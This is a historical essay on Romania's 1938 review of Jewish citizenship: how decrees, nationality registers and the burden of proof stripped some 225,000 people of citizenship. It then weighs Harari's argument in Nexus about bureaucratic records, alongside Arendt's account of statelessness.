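# Romania's 1938 review of Jewish citizenship and Harari's argument about the power of records

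## Why Jews in Romania depended on papers for their citizenship

In January 1938 the Romanian government ordered the country's Jews to prove with documents that they were citizens. By the official count, 225,222 of the 617,396 people examined in 1938 and 1939 lost their citizenship, or 36.48 per cent according to the historian Philippe Henri Blasen's *La « primauté de la nation roumaine » et les « étrangers »* (2020). In *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, Yuval Noah Harari uses his maternal grandfather's story to show how official records can determine what happens to a person. The review (many writers call it the "revision", after the Romanian *revizuirea cetățeniei*) could do so much damage because most of these people had become citizens within the previous twenty years, through a declaration or an entry in a local register, and a hostile government could reopen either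 one.

### The Old Kingdom

The 1866 constitution of the Old Kingdom (Romania within its borders before the First World War) allowed only foreigners "of the Christian rite" to be naturalised. The law treated Jews as foreigners, however long their families had lived there, so they could not be naturalised. Yad Vashem's *Roots of Romanian Antisemitism*, a chapter from the report of an international commission on the Holocaust in Romania, quotes a clause in the government's first draft under which religion would be no obstacle to citizenship. After crowds protested outside parliament and then wrecked the Jewish quarter of Bucharest, the deputies adopted the exclusion instead. The historian Ioan Scurtu (2004), in *Living Together*, traces the exclusion to the great powers, whose 1858 convention for the Romanian principalities guaranteed political rights to Christians only. But the convention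 also let local legislators extend those rights to other faiths, which they chose not to do in 1866.

In 1878 the Treaty of Berlin made recognition of Romania's independence conditional on equal rights regardless of religion. Parliament responded with a narrow constitutional amendment that granted citizenship to Jews who had fought in the war of independence. All other Jews had to apply individually and win a vote in parliament. Scurtu counts 880 veterans and several hundred individual cases up to 1918. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news service, gave about 800 and about 200. The 1899 census had found 260,015 Jews in the country, so by either count well under 1% became citizens this way.

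The end of the war changed this quickly. A decree-law of 30 December 1918 opened citizenship to adults of any religion who could prove in court that they were born in Romania and had never been subjects of another state. The courts were slow, and on 28 May 1919 another decree-law, no. 2085, dropped the requirement for proof. Jewish adults born in the Old Kingdom now only had to declare that they were born there and wanted to be citizens.

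Applicants received a certificate like the one reproduced in Centropa's *Certificate According The Romanian Citizenship For Sura Ghebergher*, from an archive of Jewish family papers and memories. On 19 July 1919, the court at Hârlău certified that Sura Avram Calman Leib, a widow with a daughter, had applied under decree no. 2085, and gave her the paper "to serve her in exercising her rights as a citizen". The surviving sheet is also dated 29 January 1938, when the court issued a legal copy, a week after the review began.

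The decree of May 1919 gave citizenship only to people who applied, so Scurtu's conclusion that all the Jews living in Romania were citizens from then on is not quite right. Shortly before the review, JTA reported an estimate that some 50,000 Romanian-born Jews had never applied. Most lived in villages and small towns and did not know about the law. They included widows of Jews who had died fighting for Romania.

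### The annexed provinces and the indigenat

After the First World War, Romania gained Bukovina from Austria, Transylvania and neighbouring districts from Hungary, and Bessarabia from Russia. About two thirds of the Jews in the 1930 census lived in these annexed provinces. Their path to citizenship seemed easier than that of Jews in the Old Kingdom. In the minorities treaty of December 1919, Romania pledged to recognise as its subjects, "with full rights and no formality", the Jews on its territory who could claim no other nationality. The constitution of 1923 ratified the decrees for the Old Kingdom and provided that religion and ethnic origin would not be obstacles to civil and political rights. Under the nationality law of February 1924, officials then had to turn these general promises into lists of names.

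JTA's *Our Foreign News Letter* published a protest that explains what the 1924 law changed. Under the peace settlement, people qualified for citizenship if they lived in the province or had been born there, and they could prove either with ordinary evidence. The new law recognised only those who could show, with an administrative document, that they had possessed "the communal rights of a native" in 1918.

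These communal rights were the indigenat, the legal membership of a home commune under Habsburg law. In Bukovina the route from the indigenat to Romanian citizenship went roughly like this:

1. Under the Habsburgs each person belonged to a home commune, which owed its members the right to live there and relief if they fell into poverty. The home commune was not always the place of residence. A shopkeeper could spend thirty years in one town and still belong to a village in another province. People gained the indigenat by birth, by marriage, by taking public office, or tacitly, and the commune was supposed to keep a register of its members.
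2. Article 56 of the 1924 law made Romanian citizens of the people who had held the indigenat in the province in 1918.
3. Commissions drew up a nationality register for each commune, the list of its recognised citizens. Anyone they left out had forty days to find proof and hand it in.
4. Officials then treated the register as the record of who was a citizen. In January 1938, when the prefecture of Câmpulung county wanted to know which Jews held citizenship, it told the town halls to use the nationality register and nothing else.

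That last instruction comes from the files of Vama, a small town in southern Bukovina. Ion Cernat (2014) published part of these files in *Revizuirea cetăţeniei evreilor din Vama, judeţul Suceava*.

Many people with a good claim could not complete step 2. The JTA letter points out that many inhabitants had fled between 1916 and 1918. Others had never enrolled in the communal register, because Austrian citizenship had not required the indigenat. Some registers no longer existed. Many of Bukovina's Jews also came from families that had moved from Galicia, and if a family had never transferred its membership, any surviving papers were in what was now Poland.

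One case from Vama illustrates how people tried to fill such a gap. Feivel Laufer needed to prove his indigenat, so he asked Nicolae Lucanu, who had been mayor in 1918, for a statement. Lucanu declared that Laufer had applied for membership of the commune "around the month of September 1918" and that the commune had admitted him, and a former councillor backed this up. Laufer's citizenship therefore rested on two men's memories of an application made twenty years earlier, some weeks before the empire collapsed.

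The nationality registers were rough too. Many entries in the list that Vama's town hall copied out in January 1938 have no year of birth. A wife called Ana and five children appear under Hersch Merdler and again, with the same names and birth years, under Hersch Schwartz. The clerks had probably entered one family under two surnames.

The 1924 law harmed Jews well before 1938. Applicants complained that communes kept their documents, including army discharge papers, and never replied, which left them nothing to appeal against within the forty days. According to JTA's *Roumanian Government Issues New Instructions for Citizenship Applicants* (1924), the interior minister had to order mayors to return the discharge papers. A couple of years later, JTA's correspondent in Cernăuți (the chief city of Bukovina, Czernowitz under the Habsburgs and now Chernivtsi in Ukraine) described crowds of Jews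 queuing every day to register as aliens, some after thirty or forty years in the country. His figure of tens of thousands would be at least a fifth of the province's Jews and is perhaps too high. He wrote that the interior minister, Octavian Goga, was enforcing the law "in all its severity". Goga, a nationalist poet from Transylvania, would be prime minister when the review began.

The official defence was that Romania could not take everyone. JTA's *Nationality Law of 1924 Not a Bad Law* reports a justice minister's answer to a Jewish senator who had asked about the stateless people of Bukovina. The minister said the Jews had first opted for other states and had then discovered that Romania was "the real El Dorado". That may be true in some cases, but the people in the queue at Cernăuți had no other state to go back to.

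A Romanian commission or court had therefore already accepted the people whose names were in the registers by the 1930s, often after an appeal.

### The claims of illegal entry and fraud

Romanian nationalists explained the registers differently. The Allies had made mass citizenship for Jews a condition of recognising Romania's new borders, and Yad Vashem's chapter describes how many leaders of the two main parties, the National Liberals and the National Peasants, resented this for the next twenty years. The far right turned the resentment into a claim about how many Jews had entered the country since 1918. *The Minister in Rumania (Gunther) to the Secretary of State*, a January 1938 despatch from the American envoy in Bucharest, Franklin Mott Gunther, reports the figures then in circulation. King Carol II said 250,000, and Alexandru C. Cuza, a veteran antisemitic politician and by then a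 minister in Goga's government, said a million. The government maintained that these people were living in Romania illegally or had acquired their citizenship by fraud.

Cuza's figure is impossible because the 1930 census counted only 756,930 Jews in the whole country, including those whose families had lived there for generations. The king's figure would mean that a third of them had arrived after the war, and the population totals show no sign of that. JTA's province-by-province figures for the end of the war add up to 787,000, more than the census counted twelve years later. The agency got these figures from an unnamed source, and emigration could mask some arrivals. According to the same JTA report, Romania never had more than 50,000 Jewish refugees at any one time. In Vama, the Jewish population fell from 618 in 1910 to 392 in 1930.

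There was some illegal entry and some corruption. Cernat, who is more sympathetic to the accusations than most, thinks many Jews entered the country unlawfully during and after the war. But the figure he gives is small. In May 1919 the authorities of Câmpulung county counted 222 foreigners, 67 of them Jews. He also finds that officials issued nationality certificates without any basis, and that a Jewish clerk at the Vama court helped applicants by moving papers around and eventually lost the post.

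Cernat's larger inference, that officials connived at Jews settling in Vama, is shakier. He bases it on a survivor's later list of 47 heads of Jewish families who came back to the town from wartime deportation, 23 of whom are missing from its nationality list. But the survivor was writing from memory and, Cernat himself complains, included Jews from neighbouring towns.

Officials also failed to distinguish fraud from clerical error. When the Cernăuți police took citizenship from about a thousand people, 900 of them Jews, the official reason was that they had obtained it "illegally or by officials' mistakes", according to JTA's *900 Czernowitz Jews Reported Stripped of Citizenship by Police*. By that reasoning, people could lose their citizenship because a clerk had made a mistake years earlier. None of this comes close to a quarter of a million false citizens.

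### The drafts of 1936 and 1937, and Goga's appointment

The plan to reopen the registers was older than Goga's government. The far-right parties had wanted a review since their foundation, and the idea entered ordinary politics under the National Liberal prime minister Gheorghe Tătărescu. *Discursive Strategies in the Central Press about the Revision of Romanian Citizenship* (Drăgușin 2023) shows that the demand reached the Bucharest newspapers only in 1936 and 1937, through stories about presumed frauds and a scandal over one man's papers, the Marton Hertz case. Nicolae Drăgușin, the historian who has worked most closely on this stage, argues that the campaign prepared the public to accept the review.

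Proposals for legislation followed. Drăgușin (2025), in *Who is a Citizen Among Citizens?*, reconstructs two draft laws and the debate over them in parliament and the press between 15 December 1936 and 28 May 1937. One draft came from Pamfil Șeicaru, the editor of the newspaper *Curentul*, and the other from the Ministry of Justice. Drăgușin's earlier article counts three initiatives. He reads the drafts as an attempt to redefine the sovereign people, so that taking part in politics would depend on ethnic origin instead of a person's own will. The sweeping draft that a parliamentary commission took up in December 1936 never became law, but it came up under a mainstream cabinet, a year before Goga took office. Blasen (2018), in *L’émancipation graduelle des Juifs de Roumanie et la révision de la citoyenneté*, also concludes that the Romanian state began to contest its own grants of citizenship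 in 1936.

The idea came to power because of a stalemate. In the election of December 1937, the National Liberals fell short of the 40 per cent that would have given them a majority. The National Peasants came second with 20.40 per cent, and the party of the Iron Guard, Romania's main fascist movement, came third with 15.58 per cent. Goga and Cuza's National Christian Party came fourth with 9.15 per cent, or 281,167 votes.

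Blasen (2018), in *De la nomination du cabinet Goga au coup dʼÉtat*, traces King Carol's reasoning through his diary. Carol had fallen out with the leader of the National Peasants, and the head of the Iron Guard had refused to give up control of his movement in exchange for the premiership. That left Goga, whom Carol considered the least bad option. He expected such an antisemitic government to fail soon, which would free him to take stronger measures against the parties. As a precaution, he put Armand Călinescu, whom he trusted, in charge of the interior ministry and the police.

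King Carol II appointed Goga prime minister on 28 December 1937. The programme of Goga's party already called for the removal of Jews and other foreigners who had arrived since the peace after the First World War and become citizens "by deceit". As the new ministers took office, JTA reported that the Romanian press expected at least 40,000 Jews to lose their citizenship.

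## How the 1938 review worked and what it did

### The January decree

On 11 January 1938, two weeks after Goga took office, the Ministry of Justice asked how many Jews held recognised citizenship. The prefecture of Câmpulung county gave its town halls three days to answer, according to the Vama files that Cernat published. The January decree (Decree-law 169) did not appear in the official gazette until 22 January. Gunther sent a translation to Washington five days later and called the decree the "key stone" of the new government's policy.

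For Jews in the annexed provinces the procedure went like this:

1. The mayor of each commune drew up a list of the Jews in its nationality register. Vama's town hall finished its list on 28 January and put a copy on its noticeboard.
2. Everyone on the list had 20 days to prove that they met the conditions of the 1924 law. In Bukovina that meant proving the indigenat all over again.
3. Anyone who brought no proof within the 20 days counted as having admitted that they had never qualified.

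Jews in the Old Kingdom who had become citizens under the decree of May 1919 faced the same deadline and the same penalty. They had to produce:

- a birth certificate
- evidence that their parents had lived in Romania, if they themselves were born abroad
- evidence that they had not been citizens of a foreign country
- evidence of army recruitment, or of mobilisation after 1913
- any other documents under the 1919 decree.

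The 1919 decree had asked only for a declaration, so many of these people had probably never collected the papers they now had 20 days to find. The third item also required them to prove a negative.

Even if a court or an appeals commission had confirmed someone's citizenship, the courts could reopen the case on their own initiative or after a complaint, though the person could appeal in these cases.

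Yad Vashem's chapter puts the deadline at 40 days from the publication of the lists. Gunther's figure of 20 days is probably the original one, because he worked from the text of the decree in the week it came out.

As written, the decree applied to anyone who had become a citizen through the registers, the post-war decrees or the courts, but the mayors listed only Jews. Germans and Hungarians with the same kind of register entry did not have to prove their right to citizenship. Gunther thought this might be unconstitutional. A Romanian judicial commission found that the decree broke the constitution's ban on different treatment by race or religion, according to the Grey River Argus' *Roumanian Jews* (1938), a New Zealand newspaper's summary of a *Daily Telegraph* report.

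Blasen describes chaos in the town halls and courts during the 20 days, as crowds of people asked for documents and handed in their files at the same time.

### The March decree

King Carol dismissed Goga on 10 February, after 44 days in office. The review had helped bring the government down. Jews withdrew their savings, sold their shares and stopped trading. In *L'antisémitisme en Roumanie dans l'entre-deux-guerres et la réaction politique des Juifs* (2021), the historian Carol Iancu blames the resulting paralysis for Goga's fall. Yad Vashem's chapter also describes pressure from Britain and France, and a last-minute pact between Goga and the Iron Guard that the king would not tolerate.

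The next day the king declared the constitution of 1923 invalid, which removed the legal basis for the judicial commission's objection. He kept the review under his new prime minister, Miron Cristea, the patriarch of the Romanian Orthodox Church. Arhire (2019), in *The Governing of Patriarch Miron Cristea and His Policy toward Jews*, writes that Cristea adopted no laws against Jews but preserved the ones he inherited. This is a little generous, since his government issued the March decree.

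This second decree, of 8 March 1938, gave people 50 days to lay their proofs before a court, and up to 20 more if necessary. They could also appeal. Gunther thought it less drastic than the first and more carefully drafted. It set out who qualified:

- In the annexed provinces, Jews qualified if they could prove that they had been natives of the province in 1918, as Austro-Hungarian or Russian subjects, and had not since opted for another nationality.
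- In the Old Kingdom, the decree recognised Jews born in the country or to parents settled there, those who had complied with the recruitment law or served in the campaigns from 1913 onwards, and the widows and legitimate children of men killed in those wars.
- Jews whom the state had naturalised by individual law or decree did not have to prove anything. Nor did those with political rights as inhabitants of Dobruja, a region on the Black Sea.

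Voting in a foreign country, or serving another state without permission, counted as opting for its nationality. The decree applied to anyone who had professed the Jewish faith on 1 December 1918, so converting later did not exempt anyone.

Applicants could now use two kinds of evidence for the indigenat, as the Ministry of Justice explained in an April circular that Cernat found in Vama. If the commune had a well-kept register, the town hall could issue a certificate from it. Otherwise applicants could show by other means how they had gained membership, which helped people whose commune had lost its register.

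These were improvements, but people who brought no proof still lost their citizenship automatically. The burden of proof lay on the individual, although the state had granted the citizenship and kept many of the records.

Britain tried to change this in May 1938. Four Jewish organisations had petitioned the League of Nations, which supervised the minorities treaty, about the review. Before the League's council met, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, spent an hour with his Romanian counterpart, Nicolae Petrescu-Comnen. According to JTA's *Rumania Rejects Compromise on Citizenship Revision to Ignore Petitions*, Halifax was believed to be offering a compromise under which the Romanian government would have to prove that a person had acquired citizenship illegally. People who filed late or not at all would then have remained citizens unless officials built a case against them. Petrescu-Comnen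 refused, saying the review was an internal affair. A League committee of three states studied the question but took no conclusive action.

### The official count and the official reasons

Iancu dates the end of the review to 15 September 1939, and the government published the result that November. JTA reported that of the 617,396 people examined, 392,174 kept their citizenship and 225,222 lost it. According to Yad Vashem's chapter, 73,253 of 203,423 families lost their citizenship. The number of people who lost it was more than five times the press's early forecast of at least 40,000.

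About 30 per cent of Romania's Jews lost their citizenship, which is the figure Blasen uses. Iancu gives 36.7 per cent, but that is roughly the share of the people examined who lost it.

Earlier partial results, which the Ministry of Justice published in late June 1938, were far worse. They showed that 80 per cent of those investigated had lost their citizenship, according to JTA's *80% of Jews Examined Lose Rumanian Citizenship; Face Business Ouster* (1938). Three weeks before, 395,183 people had been called for examination. Eighty per cent of that would be about 316,000, well above the final total, so the ministry had either decided only some of the cases or later restored many people's citizenship on appeal. The early results probably included many people who had filed nothing, because those cases were the quickest to decide and always ended in a loss.

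The government also gave reasons for the losses of citizenship. Sonia Tomara, the *New York Herald Tribune*'s correspondent in Bucharest, reported the percentage for each reason, and JTA passed the figures on. The headcounts below are those percentages of the official total.

| Official reason | Share of those who lost citizenship | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Documents not supplied in time | 33% | 74,000 |
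| Requirements not met | 35% | 79,000 |
| Convicted of fraud | 11.5% | 26,000 |
| No reason reported | 20.5% | 46,000 |

About a fifth of the losses therefore have no reported reason. The two largest groups are also hard to interpret. A person who missed the deadline may have been entitled to citizenship. "Requirements not met" could mean that a family had arrived in 1925, or that it had lived in Bukovina for three generations and its commune had lost the register. Only the fraud cases clearly match the accusation behind the review, and they come to about a tenth of the 250,000 illegal arrivals that King Carol had claimed.

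Some applicants filed papers late or not at all because they lacked money. A JTA survey during the review found that applicants needed numerous documents, that the fees were considerable, and that people who could not afford them made up "the bulk" of those losing their nationality, though it gave no numbers. According to Blasen, Jewish leaders gave a similar explanation, blaming overzealous officials and the cost of files and travel. Applicants may have had to pay more than the fees, since Iancu reports that badly paid officials were already selling documents to applicants in the 1920s.

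In 1939 the government issued two decree-laws that let ethnic Romanians and members of other minorities enter the nationality registers after the deadline, but Jews did not benefit. JTA quotes one such extension, as a Chișinău newspaper printed it on 30 October, as stating that Jewish inhabitants "do not come under the provisions of this law". Blasen thinks the government extended the deadline for practical reasons. The review had already produced a large group of people who could not work and whom the government could not expel, and it did not want to add to them.

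### The review in Vama

In the files for one town, Vama, Cernat counts 428 people on the nationality list. In August 1938 the local court certified a list of 69 people whom it had struck off for lack of any proof of indigenat. A week later the town hall listed another 19 names for removal, 15 of them people who had died and four of them heads of families who had left the country. That left 340. The 69 people struck off by the court were 16 per cent of the original list, less than half the national rate.

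A former mayor had vouched from memory for Feivel Laufer, who is not among the 69, so the mayor's statement was apparently enough. According to Cernat, Wolf Bernstein had applied to every competent office well before 1938, but the court struck him off together with his wife and daughter. Adolf Wechsler, born in 1850, lost his citizenship at about 88. More than half of the court's 46 entries are women listed without a husband. They may have belonged to the commune through a father or husband whose papers they did not have.

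Errors in the register affected the result. The court struck off Hersch Schwartz, his wife Ana and their five children, whom clerks had probably also entered under the name Merdler, but it left the Merdler entry in place. If this was one family, either seven of the 69 were duplicates or seven people had become foreigners under one surname while remaining citizens under the other.

The court's list was supposed to be final, but someone later circled eight of the numbers and put brackets by nine more. Cernat suspects that people were still making secret arrangements, which would fit his claim that a clerk at the court had done favours for applicants. The marks could just as well record appeals.

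Officials also accepted many claims in Târnăveni, a town in Transylvania. The town hall's 251-page file, *Revision of Romanian Citizenship for Jews* (1938), contains petitions against the loss of citizenship that were "often approved", according to the catalogue. Two towns are too few to explain the national figure, but a person's chances probably depended a good deal on the local town hall and court.

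### Life without citizenship

Some Jews lost their work while their citizenship was still under review, because professional associations used the January decree as a pretext to suspend them. According to Blasen, the royal government corrected these abuses in law, and at first it left denationalised Jews alone, probably because King Carol was hoping to visit Britain. Local authorities acted sooner. In June 1938, for example, the municipality of Cernăuți gave denationalised owners two weeks to liquidate their businesses.

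For several months the legal position of these people was unclear. In July a commission at the Ministry of Justice divided them into those who had lived in Romania or the new provinces before 1918 and those who had settled there later, with stricter supervision for the later arrivals. JTA's *Rumania Names Commission to Map Fate of Denationalized Jews* (1938) adds that Jewish circles thought the denationalized Jews might either become foreigners or return to the status of Jews before the war, who could practise any profession and serve in the army but could not hold government posts.

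The government chose the first. A decree later that year placed them and their children under the laws on foreigners, and they had a month from notification to apply for a residence permit. JTA's *Disfranchised Rumanian Jews Not Immediate Danger of Expulsion Geneva Delegation Holds* also reports that a spokesman for the Romanian delegation at the League promised no action against denationalised Jews before 1940. He said the government did not intend to disfranchise Jews who were born in Romania or had taken part in the war.

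The Jews who lost their citizenship in the review included decorated soldiers, veterans, war widows and orphans, according to Arhire, who draws on the historian Jean Ancel. Most had no other nationality, and they could not travel because the authorities had annulled their passports.

Their position became much worse after November 1938. The king had made his visit to Britain, and his government had arranged the murder of the Iron Guard's leader. According to Blasen, the government now wanted to show that it was no less nationalist than the Guard, and to placate Germany. A new decree-law made employers pay stamp duties if they kept denationalised Jewish staff. Shopkeepers had to pay the same duties at a fixed rate, regardless of their profits. Blasen concludes that this measure alone created a Jewish proletariat about as large as the population of Ploiești, a city of roughly 80,000 people.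 Lya Benjamin, a historian who lived through the period, told Radio Romania International that the main rights people lost with their citizenship were the rights to employment and property.

Jews who lost their citizenship still had the duties of citizens. When Romania mobilised in September 1939, the army called them up, as JTA's *Rumania Mobilizes Denationalized Jews* (1939) reports.

Some time after the official count, the Supreme Court rejected a denationalised Jew's argument that the review broke article 5 of the constitution, under which ethnic origin and religion must not prevent anyone from obtaining civil and political rights. According to JTA, the judges ruled that neither the 1938 law nor any other Romanian legislation contradicted the guarantee of equality. JTA also cites a newspaper report that appeal courts in Sibiu, Chișinău and Cernăuți had unanimously dismissed similar suits.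 The judicial commission of February 1938 had reached the opposite conclusion about the January decree, but under the old constitution. The 1938 constitution kept equality before the law, but Blasen finds that the government interpreted it as a "mathematical justice" that favoured ethnic Romanians.

### The racial statute, deportation and the return of citizenship

The Jews who had passed the review soon lost their advantage. On 8 August 1940 King Carol signed a statute that separated "Romanians by blood" from those who were merely Romanian citizens. It sorted Jews into three categories by when they had arrived and how they had become citizens. Most fell into the third category, which covered those naturalised under the decrees of 1919. They could no longer work in public service, become lawyers or career officers, buy property, sit on company boards or own a business in the countryside.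 Yad Vashem's *The Exclusion of Jews from Romanian Society during the Antonescu Governments* points out that the statute took away no one's citizenship, because by then citizenship was "irrelevant".

From 1941 the wartime dictator Ion Antonescu deported Jews from Bukovina and other regions to Transnistria, in occupied Ukraine, where many of them died. Historians treat the review and the persecution that followed as stages of one policy. Blasen sees the exclusion of Jews from late registration in 1939 as a forerunner of the segregation of August 1940. Yad Vashem's earlier chapter traces a continuous purpose from Goga to Antonescu, who said that Romania was fulfilling the ideals of Goga and Cuza.

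Historians have not shown that losing citizenship in 1938 or 1939 decided who was deported, and the evidence from Vama suggests that it did not. Moses Than and Iacob Vogelfänger were on the town's nationality list and not among the 69 people struck off, yet both names are on a survivor's list of heads of families who came back from Transnistria. Cernat reports that six Jewish families escaped deportation because the local economy needed them.

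Romania repealed its anti-Jewish legislation on 19 December 1944, but people still needed certificates to show that they were citizens. After the war, the provisional town council of Bucharest issued instructions for granting new ones. JTA's *Rumania Scraps 1938 Law Which Deprived Thousands of Jews of Their Citizenship* reports that the council described the 1938 law as having a "racial character" and told officials to disregard any loss of citizenship resulting from it.

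## What Harari argues from the case

Harari's maternal grandfather, probably Bruno Luttinger from Cernăuți, was one of the Jews the Romanian state persecuted through its paperwork, and he had to flee the country. Harari tells the story near the end of chapter 3 of *Nexus*, "Documents: The Bite of the Paper Tigers", to explain why he can "sympathize with the suspicion of government bureaucracies".

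One entry in SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide, attributes the grandfather's flight to "bureaucratic chaos", but elsewhere SuperSummary attributes it to the persecution of Jews by a bureaucratic state. The difference matters because better-run offices might have saved him from chaos but could have made persecution worse.

### What a man from Cernăuți had to prove

A young man who was born in Cernăuți and had lived there all his life would still have needed the indigenat. In 1938, he might have had to prove where his father had belonged twenty years earlier, in an empire that no longer existed.

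Some communes had lost their registers, but such losses were not widespread. Blitz's *Tracing Jewish family history in a post-Holocaust world* describes communal record books that sat on town hall shelves across Romania for over a century, until local archivists began to digitise them. Cernăuți is now in Ukraine, so this does not establish what existed there. Even if the register was missing, he could have used other evidence after March 1938.

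Leaving was difficult too. The authorities had annulled the passports of denationalised Jews. The historian Zvi Yavetz, who remembered those months vividly, wrote that the British, who governed Palestine, refused poor Jews but offered "capitalist certificates" to emigrants who could put £1,000 in a bank there. He thought that many wealthy Jews could have escaped after Goga's fall, and that his own grandfather could have left Cernăuți in 1938. Jews who had lost their livelihoods along with their citizenship had far fewer options.

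### The argument of chapter 3

The chapter before this one is about stories, which Harari thinks first allowed large numbers of strangers to cooperate. Chapter 3 is about what stories cannot do. People remember an epic poem or a long television series easily, but a state also has to keep track of things like who owns which field. The argument has four premises:

1. Large societies need written records. A reader's page of highlights, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, quotes the example of land. In a community without writing, a field was yours because your neighbours agreed that it was and asked before grazing animals on it. No king could remember the owners of every field in hundreds of villages, which limited how far a central government could control land. Documents removed that limit.
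2. Records create some of the things they record. Pain exists in one person's mind. Laws, currencies and nations are intersubjective realities, which exist because many people exchange information about them. Debts and citizenship belong in this group. Harari also discusses revolts in which crowds destroyed documents and debts together. If nobody can prove a debt, the borrower may in practice owe nothing.
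3. Officials sort the world into fixed categories. An archive is useless if nobody can find anything in it, so bureaucrats divide reality into what Harari calls drawers and decide which document goes in which. The drawers then influence how people think. His example is a university, where the study of COVID-19 falls between mathematics, biology and history.
4. Few people understand the system, so power passes to those who run it. Harari thinks all bureaucracies, good and bad, are hard to understand, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular one is helping or harming people. Evolution prepared people to understand death by a tiger, he writes, but not "death by a document".

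The second premise comes from the theory of information that Harari sets out at the start of the book. He thinks the defining feature of information is that it connects things, whether or not it is true. Horoscopes have brought couples together and guided emperors. DNA contains no description of a heart, yet it helps to build one. Harari contrasts this theory with the common assumption that information is an attempt to describe reality and that more of it brings us closer to the truth, which he calls the naive view. On his theory, a citizenship register both describes a population and connects each person on it to a state.

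Harari does not oppose bureaucracy itself. He points out that hospitals have departments, protocols and many forms, and still cure people. Schools and sewage systems also depend on administration. His main example is cholera in Victorian London, where an investigation of the deaths led to an administration that kept the water clean. He ends the chapter by comparing this story with his grandfather's, and concludes that powerful information networks can do good or harm, depending on "how they are designed and used".

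*Reflections on Chapter 6 of Harari’s Nexus*, an anonymous page on the Philosophics blog that also covers chapter 3, objects that Harari credits bureaucracy with one doctor's hard work. The doctor, John Snow, traced an 1854 outbreak in Soho to a water pump. But he took his list of the dead from the General Register Office, which routinely recorded deaths. Without those records he would have had a much harder time finding the pattern, so Harari's example survives this objection. The page's other objection, that Harari picks convenient cases, is stronger. One success and one disaster show that records can help or harm, but they are little evidence of which is more likely.

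### How well the premises fit Romania

Harari's safest premise is the need for written records, but Romania's records still depended heavily on memory. Feivel Laufer of Vama apparently kept his citizenship because a former mayor remembered his application. This resembles the agreement among neighbours that Harari associates with communities without writing. The central government had taken control of deciding who was a citizen, but it still relied on local people for some of the information.

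Citizenship is an example of what Harari calls an intersubjective reality. The people who lost it were the same people in the same towns the next day, and post-war officials could restore it by agreeing to disregard the loss.

However, he describes such realities as existing in stories that large numbers of people share, and the review did not depend on widely shared beliefs. A woman's neighbours and employer could all have thought of her as Romanian, and it would have made no difference if the court disagreed. The outcome depended on the beliefs of the few officials whom the law had authorised to decide. Clerks had apparently entered the Vama family twice, under different surnames, and no neighbour would have believed that they were foreigners under one and citizens under the other.

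Harari's argument also needs another step, because a record's power depends on the rule somebody chooses for missing records. In Romania, a lost certificate could make someone a foreigner because the burden of proof lay on the individual. Under the compromise that Britain proposed, the same gaps in the archives would have protected people.

Harari's premise about drawers explains part of the review. For example, the official reason "requirements not met" grouped very different families together. But he attributes rigid categories to the need to find documents again, and that need cannot explain why mayors listed only Jews, which was a political choice.

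The difficulty of understanding bureaucracy seems to matter least here. It does fit the Jews in villages who never applied for citizenship in 1919 because they had not heard of the law. By 1938, though, people understood the threat well enough to withdraw their savings within weeks. They needed more time, more money and officials willing to help, and a clear explanation of the procedure would not have given them any of these.

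The review destroyed many livelihoods but has no proven link to who was later deported, so "death by a document" would also be too strong a description.

### Records or political will

The biggest objection to treating the case as a story about documents is that an antisemitic government had already chosen its victims. On this view, the records were just a tool, and Goga would have found another without them.

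Much of the evidence supports this. Goga's party had promised to strip Jews of citizenship before it had a procedure for doing so. The 1939 extensions of the deadline excluded Jews, and the racial statute of August 1940 took rights away even from Jews who had passed the review.

Other countries took rights away from Jews without relying on missing documents. *Stateless Jews and the Politics of Papers, 1918–1948*, a teaching guide from the Posen Library, describes how Vichy France stripped rights from thousands of recently naturalised Jews from eastern Europe, and from Algerian Jews who had become French in 1870. The Algerian Jews lost their rights even if they still had their certificates. A government willing to take away a whole group's rights by law does not need to check each person's papers, though it still needs some way to know who belongs to the group.

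About 64 per cent of the people examined in Romania kept their citizenship, and hostility towards Jews cannot explain why one Jewish family passed and another failed. The procedure explains much of the difference. Many people lost their citizenship because they missed a deadline, while others could keep it because an archive had survived or a former mayor was still alive to vouch for them.

Political will still played some part here, because officials could be strict or generous with the same file. The statistics would show much the same result whether a clerk was hostile or a register was missing, so historians would need case files from many more towns to tell the two causes apart.

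The procedure also made the measure look lawful. Romania had promised in the minorities treaty to recognise its Jews as citizens, so a decree that openly cancelled the citizenship of every Jew would have been hard to defend at the League of Nations. A check on whether people had obtained their papers properly was easier to defend, and the government told the League it was an internal affair. Romanian courts later accepted the review as compatible with equality before the law. It is hard to know how many people the legal form persuaded, but it did not persuade the Jewish organisations that petitioned the League.

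Papers could even defeat the aims of a government that relied on them. Posen Library credits Adolfo Kaminsky, a forger in the French Resistance, with saving at least 14,000 lives. Forged papers worked because the police and officials looking for Jews had to rely on documents to identify them.

These two positions mostly answer different questions. Political will explains why Romania examined Jews and not Germans, and why it refused to shift the burden of proof. The procedure largely explains which of the Jews examined lost their citizenship. Harari's conclusion is compatible with this, since he says that a network's effects depend on how people use it as well as how they design it. But "use" understates the main cause, which was a government's decision to turn on its own citizens, and a reader who took the episode as a warning about paperwork in general would miss that cause.

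Fewer records would not necessarily have helped either. The nationality registers gave officials a convenient list of Jews to investigate, but many of those Jews lost their citizenship because a different record, the old communal register, was missing or inaccessible. With more complete records, they would have kept it.

### Arendt on statelessness

Hannah Arendt, the German-Jewish political theorist, fled Nazi Europe and was stateless for many years. She wrote about the experience in the essay "We Refugees" and developed a theory of statelessness in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She starts from the political community and asks what happens to someone who no longer belongs to one, whereas Harari starts from the document and what it can do to a person.

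Arendt answers that stateless people suffer something worse than the loss of particular rights. A prisoner loses the right to move about freely but keeps a recognised place in the law, and can have a lawyer and a trial. Stateless people may be free to move about and may even be treated kindly, but no state owes them anything. They have lost a community that is obliged to take their claims seriously. Arendt called what they lack the "right to have rights".

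This explains some features of the review that Harari's account leaves unclear. Romania placed denationalised Jews under its laws on foreigners, but most of them lacked what an ordinary foreigner has, a consulate to complain to and a country to return to. The League of Nations had created the Nansen passport for refugees in the 1920s, especially Russians and Armenians, but Posen Library describes its protection as weak. Arendt was also sceptical of the minorities treaties, whose guarantee failed in Romania. She thought they were an open admission that only people of the dominant nationality could count on the full protection of a state's institutions, while everyone else needed a special guarantee from outside.

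*Statelessness as a political existential predicament*, an article on Arendt and other German-Jewish thinkers, describes how politics had intruded on their private lives while statelessness kept them out of public life, where they might have responded. The March decree similarly intruded on private life when it used the faith a person had professed on 1 December 1918 to decide who had to prove citizenship.

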